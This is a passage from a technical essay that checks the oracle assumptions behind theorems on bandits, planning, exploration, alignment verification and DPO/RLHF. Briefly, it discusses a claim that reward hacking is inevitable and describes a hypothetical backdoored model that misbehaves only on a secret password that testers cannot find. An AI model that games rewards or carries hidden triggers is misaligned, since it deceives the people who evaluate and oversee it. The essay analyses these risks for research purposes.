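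In the first construction, the agent explores too much. Q gives the event "arm 1 is better" 99% of the probability it has under Π, and moves the rest to "arm 2 is better". KL(Π, Q) is then at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Even when the posterior is certain that arm 1 is better, the agent still plays arm 2 in 1% of rounds, for a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds. Regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the theorem's conclusion is false, but the damage is proportional to the error. Once the posterior is certain, if KL(Π, Q) is at most ε, the agent plays the wrong arm in at most a fraction 1 − e^(−ε) of rounds.

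In the second construction, the agent explores too little. It starts out 99% sure, wrongly, that arm 2 is better, and the rewards of arm 2 carry no information about the difference between the arms. Q assigns probability 1 to arm 2 being better, so KL(Q, Π) is again ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The agent therefore plays arm 2, and since the rewards don't correct its belief, the error stays the same and it plays the wrong arm in every round. Its regret over a million rounds is 100,000.

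The same numerical error can therefore cause either 1% or 100% of the agent's maximum possible loss. If we swap the measures, KL(Q, Π) grows without limit in the first construction as the posterior becomes certain, and KL(Π, Q) is infinite in the second because Q gives zero probability to an event with 1% probability under Π.

Forced exploration repairs the second failure. Phan and colleagues let the agent play a random arm with a probability, such as 1/t, that tends to zero but whose sum over time is infinite. Under mild conditions on the rewards, every arm then gets enough plays for the posterior to concentrate on the best one. Q must concentrate on the same arm, because a bound on KL(Q, Π) prevents it from keeping weight on an arm that the posterior has ruled out. The repair works for every α ≤ 0, even if the error is a large constant. It does not fix the first failure, where the posterior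 is already right.

Their simulations support this. In a two-armed problem, forced exploration lowered the regret of an approximation that was too narrow but not of one that was too wide. It also helped two practical methods, variational inference and ensemble sampling, in a 50-armed problem. But the theorem guarantees only that average regret eventually tends to zero. A rate of 1/t gives about 14 forced plays in the first million rounds, or 7 per arm with two arms, so the posterior could take a very long time to settle.

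Bounding the error in both directions gives a much stronger result. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) studies arms with rewards of 0 or 1. It requires two divergences, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0, to stay under some constant. Its algorithm, Enhanced Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound, computes a high quantile of each arm's approximate posterior, rather than drawing samples, and plays the arm with the highest one. The choice of quantile is adjusted to allow for errors in the tail. The algorithm's regret grows only like log T, the best possible rate, however large the constant is. The paper also proves that a bound on one divergence alone is not enough, either for this algorithm or Thompson sampling. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024)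 studies problems in which the expected reward is a linear function of known features. It proves that Thompson sampling keeps its usual rate there under the same kind of two-sided condition, with larger constants.

A large constant error does no harm because the posterior narrows as data accumulate, so a fixed bound on the divergence requires more and more accuracy. The assumption is therefore harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the approximation has the right width but its centre is always off by 0.01. After N plays the divergence is about N × 0.01²/2, which is 0.5 after 10,000 plays and 50 after a million. Any constant bias in the centre eventually breaks the condition. The 2022 paper presents the condition as suitable for methods with a systematic bias, such as variational inference, but that is true only if the bias shrinks along with the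 posterior. When developers can't compute the exact posterior, they can't compute the divergence either, so they have to estimate it on smaller problems where the posterior is known.

### Learning with approximate inference

An oracle can have a good guarantee of its own and still make learning impossible. Kulesza and Pereira show this in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* for structured prediction, where a model labels several linked items together, such as the words of a sentence. The model scores every possible labelling, and an inference algorithm searches for the highest-scoring one. Training adjusts the model's weights until the right labelling scores highest.

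Their example has three items joined in a triangle. The first can have label A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. Each pair that agrees earns a score, but only one pair can agree at a time, so exact inference picks the pair with the highest score. Linear programming relaxation, a common approximation, also allows fractional labels, so it can give every item half of each of its two labels and earn half of each pair's score. The relaxed score is never more than 1.5 times the best score from exact inference, so the approximation has a fairly good guarantee.

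Suppose the training inputs are (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4), and the pair with the largest number should agree. The model multiplies each number by a weight. With exact inference, equal weights label every input correctly. With the relaxation, the best real answer for the first input scores 4, but the half-and-half answer scores (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5, so the relaxation chooses it.

No other weights solve the problem. To get all three inputs right, each weight must be more than three quarters of each of the others. If the first weight is w, the half-and-half answer to the first input then earns more than

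½(4w + 3 × ¾w + 3 × ¾w) = 4.25w,

which is above the 4w for the right answer. Realizability holds for the model with exact inference and fails for the same model with approximate inference. It is therefore not enough to check that some setting of the weights would work in principle.

Even if good weights exist, training may not find them. Kulesza and Pereira also study loopy belief propagation, an inference method that repeatedly passes messages between neighbouring items about their likely labels. This method has no comparable guarantee in general. In a small example, a model using it labels both training cases correctly with the weights (1, −1). The perceptron, a simple training algorithm that changes the weights after each mistake, starts at (0, 0). Its corrections assume exact inference, and each pass through the data changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), so they move steadily away from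 the solution and training never stops.

The relaxation can still be safe to use with the perceptron. Kulesza and Pereira prove that the number of mistakes is finite if some weights score the right answer above every alternative, including the fractional ones, by a clear margin. This is the usual perceptron condition, except that it refers to the inference algorithm actually in use.

### Planning with small errors

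In planning, the final bound usually includes the oracle's error multiplied by a factor that can be enormous. Value iteration, a standard planning method, estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there. Later rewards count for less because each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ below 1. The method repeatedly replaces each estimate with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. In approximate value iteration, each update may be wrong by up to ε in any state.

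A bound on the resulting loss takes two steps:

1. Each update adds an error of up to ε and shrinks the earlier ones by γ. In the long run the estimates are off by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).
2. An agent that trusts these estimates may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one. Each decision can therefore cost up to 2γε/(1 − γ). Added up over all future steps, with discounting, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

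With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the estimates are off by at most 1, but the bound on the loss is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no policy can lose more than 100 and the bound is vacuous. The error in each update would have to be about 0.00005 for the bound to fall to 1.

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the formula cannot be improved in general. In its example, an agent in a chain of states can either move on without penalty or stay where it is and be penalised, so it should always move on. Well-placed errors of size ε make the two actions look equally good in one state. If the agent breaks the tie wrongly, it stays there forever. With the numbers above, the penalty for staying approaches 1.98 per step in states far along the chain, and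 the total loss approaches 198.

They also found a simple way to lower the bound. Value iteration produces a new policy with every update, and the agent normally uses only the last one. If it cycles through all of them, from newest to oldest, the bound falls to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 here. Cycling through only the last 100 policies gives 3.1. The oracle is just as inaccurate, but its errors no longer make the agent keep repeating the same mistake.

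Both bounds use the largest error over all states. A neural network's average error on a test set can be 0.01 while its error in a few rare states is far greater, in which case the bounds with ε = 0.01 do not apply.

### A test for sorting guarantees

We can classify a guarantee by holding the oracle's error at a constant ε and calculating how much average loss per round, beyond the comparator's, the worst permitted oracle can cause as the number of rounds grows.

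- If this shortfall tends to zero as ε does, the guarantee degrades gradually. The next step is to put in realistic numbers, because the bound may still be vacuous, as in the planning example.
- If the shortfall does not tend to zero but the learner still stays close to a fixed multiple of the comparator's loss, the guarantee weakens to a lesser standard. Multiply the comparator's expected losses by α and decide whether that many would be acceptable.
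- If neither holds, the guarantee collapses. Only the perfect oracle has it, and no oracle with a constant error does, however small the error.

Whether a small oracle error destroys the guarantee depends on the combination of algorithm and error measure. Thompson sampling degrades gradually in the first construction and collapses in the second.

When a theorem covers only an exact oracle, a quick way to test whether a small error destroys the guarantee is to list the answers that error would allow on a typical call and suppose the oracle always returns the most harmful one. For follow-the-perturbed-leader, an example with ten options that incur losses in rotation is enough to show the guarantee failing. If nobody has found either such a failure or a bound that includes the oracle's error ε, the theorem gives no guarantee for the real system, and the case for that system rests on measured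 performance.

Developers can also run the test on a small problem they can solve exactly. They can replace the exact oracle with versions that have errors of 4%, 2% and 1%, and measure the loss over long runs. If the extra loss halves each time, the method probably degrades gradually. If the extra loss hardly changes, a better optimizer is unlikely to help. The errors should consistently favour one wrong answer, because random errors tend to cancel out and can understate the loss. Developers should try both an overconfident oracle and an underconfident one.

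## Asking whether the assumed oracle can be built

A guarantee that tolerates small oracle errors still needs an oracle whose errors are small, and for some problems nobody can build one that runs in a reasonable time. In complexity theory, an oracle is sufficient for a task if some efficient algorithm can do the task by calling it, and necessary if any efficient method for the task could be used to build the oracle. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, which is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, call an oracle minimal if it is both necessary and sufficient. If a theorem assumes a stronger oracle than this, most of the difficulty may lie in building the oracle.

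Some oracles are too hard to compute in the worst case. Suppose a learner must answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and one rule on a known list gives all the right answers. The learner that makes the fewest mistakes in the worst case has to compute, at every step, Littlestone's dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary could still force. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number within a constant factor, under a common but unproved assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles. A learner can still get a weaker guarantee by taking a majority vote of the rules that have been right so far. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a list of about a thousand rules allows at most 10 mistakes.

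### What an optimization oracle buys in online learning

An offline optimization oracle is necessary for online learning, because a low-regret learner that repeatedly faces losses drawn from a fixed dataset ends up doing nearly as well as the best policy for that dataset. But it is not sufficient when the losses can follow any sequence, because Hazan and Koren proved that learning among N policies then takes time of at least order √N, even with the oracle. The oracle still helps, since learning without it takes time of order N. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the oracle reduces the time to order log N, or about 100 steps for 2^100 policies.

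The algorithm for arbitrary sequences reaches the √N limit by keeping track of leaders, the policies that have had the lowest total loss at some point. It can find the current leader with little computation by calling the oracle. If there are few leaders, the algorithm can follow just those. If there are many, it also picks about √N policies at random, which will probably include one of the last √N policies to lead. It performs nearly as well as that policy until the policy leads for the last time, and after that there are few enough leaders to follow.

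The lower bound does not depend on any unproved assumption. It also holds for games between two players with N strategies each, even if both have an oracle that returns the best response to the opponent's strategy. Faster methods such as follow-the-perturbed-leader need extra structure, for example losses that are linear in a small number of features. If a theorem guarantees fast online learning over a huge set of policies, this structure is the assumption to check.

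### Which oracle an exploring agent needs

Reinforcement learning theorists have not settled on one oracle. Golowich and colleagues remark that almost every new algorithm for the Block MDP, a standard model, uses a new set of oracles.

A robot finding its way around a building by camera illustrates a Block MDP (Markov decision process). The robot can see billions of different images, but they come from only a few rooms, and each image is enough to identify the room. What happens next depends only on the room and the robot's action. The learner has a list of possible decoders, functions that assign a room to each image. One of them is correct, but the learner isn't told which one, or what room it is in. It must find a small set of policies such that, for every room and time step, at least one policy reaches that room at that step with nearly the highest possible probability.

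Rohatgi and Foster compare two oracles for this task. One-context regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one image x, when the probability of "yes" depends only on the room. If φ is the true decoder and f(s) is the probability for room s, the oracle must return a predictor R with

E[(R(x) − f(φ(x)))²] ≤ ε.

Two-context regression makes the prediction from a pair of images, and the probability may depend on both rooms:

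E[(R(x₁, x₂) − f(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)))²] ≤ ε.

For example, it can estimate whether the second image really followed the first or came from a different run.

One-context regression is necessary because we can rewrite a prediction problem as an exploration problem. The agent sees an image, chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and reaches a "success" state with probability 1 − (a − y)², where y is the outcome (0 or 1). If y is 1 in 70% of cases for some room, choosing 0.5 succeeds 75% of the time, while choosing 0.7 succeeds 79% of the time, which is the maximum. An agent that has learned to reach the success state as often as possible has therefore learned to predict y.

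But one-context regression is not enough. Golowich and colleagues construct Block MDPs in which any algorithm with this oracle needs either exponential time or an exponentially small oracle error, assuming a standard kind of encryption is secure. In these problems, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over rooms, so the agent has nothing useful to ask the oracle to predict.

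They also prove, under a different cryptographic assumption, that exploration can take much longer than regression on the same problem. A simplified version of the construction shows why. Suppose each image contains a clue to a secret key, and the clue is right 51% of the time. A learner with accurate labels can use each clue directly. An explorer has no labels, so it has to combine two clues from the same run, and the result is right only 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time. The number of samples needed to detect a bias is inversely proportional to the square of that bias, so the explorer needs about 2,500 times as many to detect that the clues are informative.

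Two-context regression is sufficient. The algorithm that Rohatgi and Foster analyse builds up its policies one time step at a time:

1. It uses the policies found so far to reach the current step, takes an action, and records the images before and after. In about half of the pairs, it replaces the second image with one from another run.
2. It asks the oracle to predict which pairs are real. The predictions show how likely each transition is.
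3. It groups images that receive nearly the same predictions, and trains a policy to reach each group.

This oracle is also provably necessary under a mild technical condition, so it is minimal. The result ranks the oracles but does not supply a practical method. With the settings used in the proof, even a problem with two steps, two rooms and a tolerance of 0.1 requires a regression error below 10^−100.

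If the agent can reset to any image it has already seen, as in a simulator, one-context regression is enough. The agent can return to the same image many times, try different actions, and collect examples of what follows. It can then predict whether a new image came from that starting point. Since the starting point is fixed, the predictor needs only the new image as input. Without resets, the agent may never see the same image twice, so the predictor also needs the earlier image as input.

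Resets do not help enough in a slightly more general model, the Low-Rank MDP, where the probability of moving from x to x′ after action a is the inner product of two lists of numbers:

P(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ(x′)⟩.

Rohatgi and Foster give a family of such problems in which regression takes polynomial time but exploration does not, unless a well-known assumption in lattice-based cryptography is false. In a Block MDP, the answer to "which starting point did this image come from?" depends only on the image's room, but in a Low-Rank MDP it can depend on any detail of the image, and the oracle's guarantee does not cover such questions.

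| Problem | Oracle | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Block MDP with one step | One-context regression | Yes |
| Block MDP where actions have certain results | One-context regression | Yes |
| Block MDP with data that already cover every room well | One-context regression | Yes |
| General Block MDP without resets | One-context regression | No, under a cryptographic assumption |
| General Block MDP without resets | Two-context regression | Yes |
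| General Block MDP with resets | One-context regression | Yes |
| Low-Rank MDP with resets | Low-rank version of one-context regression | No, under a cryptographic assumption |

### The small print of an oracle

Two oracles with the same name can differ greatly in how hard they are to build. An optimization oracle has to find the best fit to any dataset, including one that no available function fits well. A statistical learning oracle, such as either kind of regression above, only has to succeed on independent samples and under realizability. For simple linear classifiers, polynomial-time algorithms exist for the learning problem, while the optimization problem is hard under cryptographic assumptions. A theorem that assumes an optimization oracle may therefore assume much more than its proof needs. Rohatgi and Foster say that in many cases a learning oracle can easily replace the optimization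 oracle.

A proper oracle must return a member of the given class, while an improper one may return any accurate predictor. Proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Researchers think improper learning is unlikely to be NP-hard. Engineers usually need only accurate predictions, and they can train a network larger than the class in the theorem. But if a proof uses the internal form of the oracle's answer, an accurate network of a different form doesn't meet the proof's assumption.

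Some algorithms for Block MDPs also need an oracle that solves min-max problems, in which one set of choices minimizes a quantity while another maximizes it. Golowich and colleagues note that min-max problems cause difficulties in theory and practice that plain minimization does not. Good results from ordinary training are therefore poor evidence that developers can build a min-max oracle.

### Is real data easier than the worst case?

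Worst-case hardness need not describe natural data. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can learn neural networks in general, yet gradient descent routinely trains large ones on images and text. Golowich and colleagues therefore give the agent a regression oracle and ask what is still hard. But their own examples need not describe natural data either, because they hide the rooms behind encryption, which ordinary camera images do not do.

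I think the reply is often right, but the general success of deep learning is weak evidence for any particular oracle. A better test is to make the task gradually larger and record how much training it takes to reach a fixed error on the problems the algorithm sends to the oracle. The growth is polynomial if doubling the number of steps multiplies the training required by about four each time, and exponential if every additional step doubles it. If the growth is exponential, success on small versions is little evidence of success on large ones.

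Developers can also look for the feature that makes the hard examples hard. They can run two fixed sequences of actions many times and train a classifier to tell from the final image which sequence the agent followed. If the classifier succeeds, the sequences lead to different places, and the agent has something useful to predict. If it fails, the problem may be hard or the classifier may be weak.

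Evidence from natural data doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses. Some real environments also contain the hard cases. An agent working on a computer will come across encrypted files, and no amount of training is likely to let it predict their contents.

### Why negative results carry over and positive ones may not

A lower bound is a limit that no method in a given setting can beat. If it holds for agents with unlimited computing power, it also holds for weaker agents in the same setting, since the unlimited agents could copy anything the weaker ones do. A positive result only means that some method works, and weaker agents may be unable to carry it out.

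Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, has results of both kinds. In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a score between 0 and 1 for each state. The agents start with different beliefs and continue until, with high probability, their expected scores differ by at most ε on every task. In the worst case, they must exchange a number of bits of order

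M N² log(1/ε),

however powerful they are. Ideal agents can reach agreement with a number of messages that grows linearly with D. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's bound on the time is exponential in D.

The bounds for ideal and limited agents can differ enormously, even with one task, two agents who start with the same beliefs, and very loose tolerances of one half. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, cites a bound for ideal agents that comes to 8 messages before constants. If limited agents must also be hard to distinguish from ideal ones, the bound is about 10 to the power of 19 trillion calls to basic subroutines. That figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't prove limited agents need that many calls, but it does mean they cannot rely on the ideal agents' guarantee.

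Nayebi concludes that if something is inefficient even for ideal agents, we should avoid it in practice. This follows only if the practical problem is the same as the one in the theorem. With five tasks, two agents and ε = 0.01, the general lower bound is about 130 bits, ignoring constants. With a thousand tasks and a thousand agents, it is about 6.6 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, which is still manageable for computers. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of tasks or agents is extremely large.

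The paper argues from this that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That follows only if human values consist of a vast number of objectives with almost nothing in common. If a thousand tasks depend on one shared principle, agreement on that principle can settle all of them. Safety may also require less than agreement. In a 2025 talk on this work, Nayebi granted that making a sandwich needs less agreement than running a nuclear power plant.

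The paper also claims that reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable across a large state space. One proof behind this claim covers only agents that estimate each other's beliefs by random sampling. In its exponential case, two agents' beliefs differ by only about e^(−D), and finding the difference takes about e^D samples. With 100 states, the difference is around 10^−43. Ordinary use would almost never reveal a disagreement that small, but it matters if something makes the rare state much more likely, such as an attacker looking for it. Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on the most dangerous states is therefore sensible, and it does not depend on the broader claim.

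### The trilemma for verifying alignment

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying AI systems over all possible inputs can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned system) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time) at once. Any two of these properties are possible together. For example, a procedure that certifies everything is complete and tractable.

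The first argument is that checking a property of a common type of neural network is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, a sound and complete check cannot always be fast. For systems that can carry out any computation, no algorithm can always give the right verdict, even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have a fixed context window and finite precision.

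The second argument is that a fast procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, so it cannot rule out bad behaviour on the others. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically unless x lies between those values. But a verifier that knows the 0.05 cutoff can tell them apart by trying x = 0.05. Agarwal's definition also gives the verifier the system itself, so it could read θ directly.

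The second argument therefore applies only to testers who can submit inputs but cannot inspect the system. These testers could miss a model that misbehaves only when it receives a long password that no tester will guess. Developers can examine the model's parameters, so for them the trilemma depends on the first argument alone.

That argument concerns a procedure that classifies every network correctly. A developer needs a certificate for only one network, and can choose a network that is easy to check. It is acceptable if the check rejects some other aligned networks. The certificate can also cover only a limited range of inputs.

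Agarwal tests this on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast, sound method certified up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. This is more likely due to the method's loose estimates than to the trilemma, which Agarwal takes the result to confirm. The hidden units divide the square along 32 lines into at most 529 regions, and the output is linear in each. An exact check only has to evaluate the output at the corners of these regions, which a computer can do almost instantly.

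The number of regions grows very quickly with network size, so this exact check is impractical for a large language model. Agarwal points out that even for a network developers can check, ensuring that the certified range covers the inputs the system will receive in use is harder than the verification itself.

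## Checking preference training against its theorems

RLHF and its variants are now the dominant way to align language models. Most theorems about them make four assumptions: human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the trained models can represent the right answer (realizability), the data contain enough good behaviour (coverage), and training reaches the exact optimum. If all four hold, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy.

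### From the objective to the DPO loss

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a language model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref the model at the start of preference training, and r(x, y) the reward. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the responses come from π. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) under π, and β sets how strongly it holds the model near its starting point. For any one prompt, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*), where

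π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by β · KL(π, π\*). If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, then with β = 0.1 the optimum makes the better one e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

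Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, derive the DPO loss from this formula in three steps.

1. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
2. Put this into the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt.
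3. Replace the unknown π\* with the model in training, and maximize the probability of the choices that people actually made.

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is then

−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The second step needs the Bradley–Terry model. The third needs realizability, since the model being trained must be able to equal π\*. We also need coverage and exact optimization to conclude that training on a finite set of comparisons produces π\*.

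The formula also gives a test of whether RLHF has reached its exact optimum. At the optimum for a learned reward model, the reward minus β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Developers can sample responses and calculate this difference for each. If β is 0.1 and the values for two responses are 0.3 apart, their relative odds differ from the optimal odds by a factor of e³, or about 20.

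### What the Bradley–Terry model asks of people

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so they should prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Developers can check this by asking many raters to compare the same three responses.

The model can fail badly when raters disagree. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can produce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. For such cases, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) replaces the optimal policy with a "von Neumann winner", a policy that raters prefer to any alternative at least half the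 time. In this example, choosing A, B or C with equal probability is a von Neumann winner.

When a reward function does exist, Wang and colleagues reduce learning from preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their interface connects the learning algorithm to the raters and keeps a set of reward functions that fit their answers so far.

1. The algorithm tries a sequence of actions and asks for its reward.
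2. If all the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better this sequence is than a fixed baseline, the interface returns that value without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, it asks raters to compare the sequence with the baseline many times, converts the share of votes into a reward, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

If the algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best even when every reward is wrong by up to g(ε), it can do so from human comparisons with the same number of trials. It needs on the order of d²/(α² g(ε)²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the set of reward functions and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into vote shares.

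The method needs raters to be inconsistent in a known way. Suppose they always choose the better response, and they rank A above B and B above C. We can't tell from their answers how large the differences are, so we can't tell whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in this case, and also when we don't know how the probability of choosing the better response depends on how much better it is.

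Near-certain preferences are almost as uninformative. On the Bradley–Terry curve, α is about 0.2 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 0.00005 if they differ by up to 10. That drop in α alone multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by about 19 million. Real datasets also rarely contain the repeated votes that the interface relies on. Most have one rater per comparison or report only the majority's choice, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).

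### Coverage and the base model

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training on a fixed dataset is certain to reach the optimal policy only if the data cover all prompts and responses evenly. Such coverage is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens.

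Suppose DPO starts from a model that gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and the data compare only A and B. The loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, not on the probability of C. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. If C is harmful, a model that minimizes the loss perfectly can still produce C almost every time.

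Xiong and colleagues therefore collect new comparisons during training. Their online algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons so far and calls a policy improvement oracle, which returns the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective for that reward. It then samples responses from this policy and from a second one that explores. People compare the responses, and the process repeats. For their analysis, they assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a linear function of known features.

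No one has this oracle for a language model, so researchers approximate it, for example by running DPO in each round. Starting from a model with 7 billion parameters, this approach reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and did better than ordinary DPO. This is good evidence for collecting fresh comparisons, but it doesn't measure how close each round came to the oracle's answer. Developers could estimate that with the test of exact optimization above.

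New data can come only from what the model already produces. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies the base model's computational role in this kind of exploration. Treating the base model as a sampling oracle shows why it matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, we can draw a response from π\* by sampling one from the base model, keeping it with probability e^((r − 1)/β), and otherwise trying again.

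If one response in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, this takes about 960 tries per accepted response, and 96% of the accepted responses are good. If only one in a billion is good, it takes about 22,000 tries, and almost all of the accepted responses are bad. Better optimization can't change this, because π\* itself rarely gives the good response. Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that the KL-regularized optimum only reweights responses that the base model already supports. Here, no response can become more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as it was under the base model. Developers can check coverage before training by sampling many responses to difficult prompts and counting the good ones.

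### When the models cannot represent the answer

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop the realizability assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so any difference between RLHF and DPO comes from what the models can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
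| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF still learns that reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best predict people's choices, which may be a worse policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where DPO still does worse than RLHF even if it collects new comparisons during training.

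A language model is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model generates one token at a time and must predict how well each possible continuation would turn out.

They argue that DPO also learns more slowly than a reward model when data is limited. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the part of the reward that has to be learned depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order k ln(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. They cite tests in which reward models needed 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. At 5% of 4,096 features, DPO's bound is about 2.4 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

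The faster rate also assumes an estimator that finds the best set of k features, which is another oracle. The practical version has an error bound of order √(k ln(d)/n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies only above about d² comparisons, or 17 million in this example. At that point the practical estimator's bound is about 0.01, while DPO's error is of order 0.0002. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a practical reward model learns faster than DPO.

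Their experiments are better evidence for that claim. They trained a 774-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the separate reward model did better as the data became scarcer. They also cite a larger study of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in which DPO was worse at learning the reward.

### How far trained models were from the optimum

Chen and colleagues measured how far real models are from the theoretical optimum. They used ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

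Perfect training need not reach 100%, because the KL penalty keeps some of the starting model's errors. If a share a of raters prefers y_w, the optimum satisfies

π\*(y_w|x)/π\*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β).

The optimum ranks the pair correctly when this quantity is greater than 1. Chen and colleagues calculated how often that happens on the AlpacaFarm validation set for a range of β values. The table gives the median ideal accuracy over that range. The length-normalized columns adjust for the lower probabilities of longer responses.

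| Model | Observed | Ideal | Observed, length-normalized | Ideal, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points, but optimization error is probably not the only cause. Developers trained these models on other data, which may explain part of the gap. The ideal figures may also be too high. When all the raters of a pair agree, the formula treats the preference as almost certain, even if a larger group would have been split.

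A controlled experiment avoids the first problem. Chen and colleagues trained models of three sizes with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then checked how the models ranked the training examples themselves. In the run they describe in detail, when the validation loss was lowest, the model ranked correctly fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

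Their theorem explains how this can happen. Let c = ln(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the starting model ranks the pair wrongly. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most −ln σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a pair with c = 10 and to 0.0067 for one with c = 50. A preferred response with 100 extra tokens can easily be e^50 times less likely, which gives c = 50. At a loss of 0.0067, the weight on the pair's gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start.

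Even perfect training can leave such a pair in the wrong order. If 75% of people prefer y_w and β is 0.1, the optimum shifts the log of the probability ratio by ln(3)/0.1, or about 11, so a pair with c = 50 would stay in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues had data with only one rater per comparison, so they could not distinguish these pairs from training failures.

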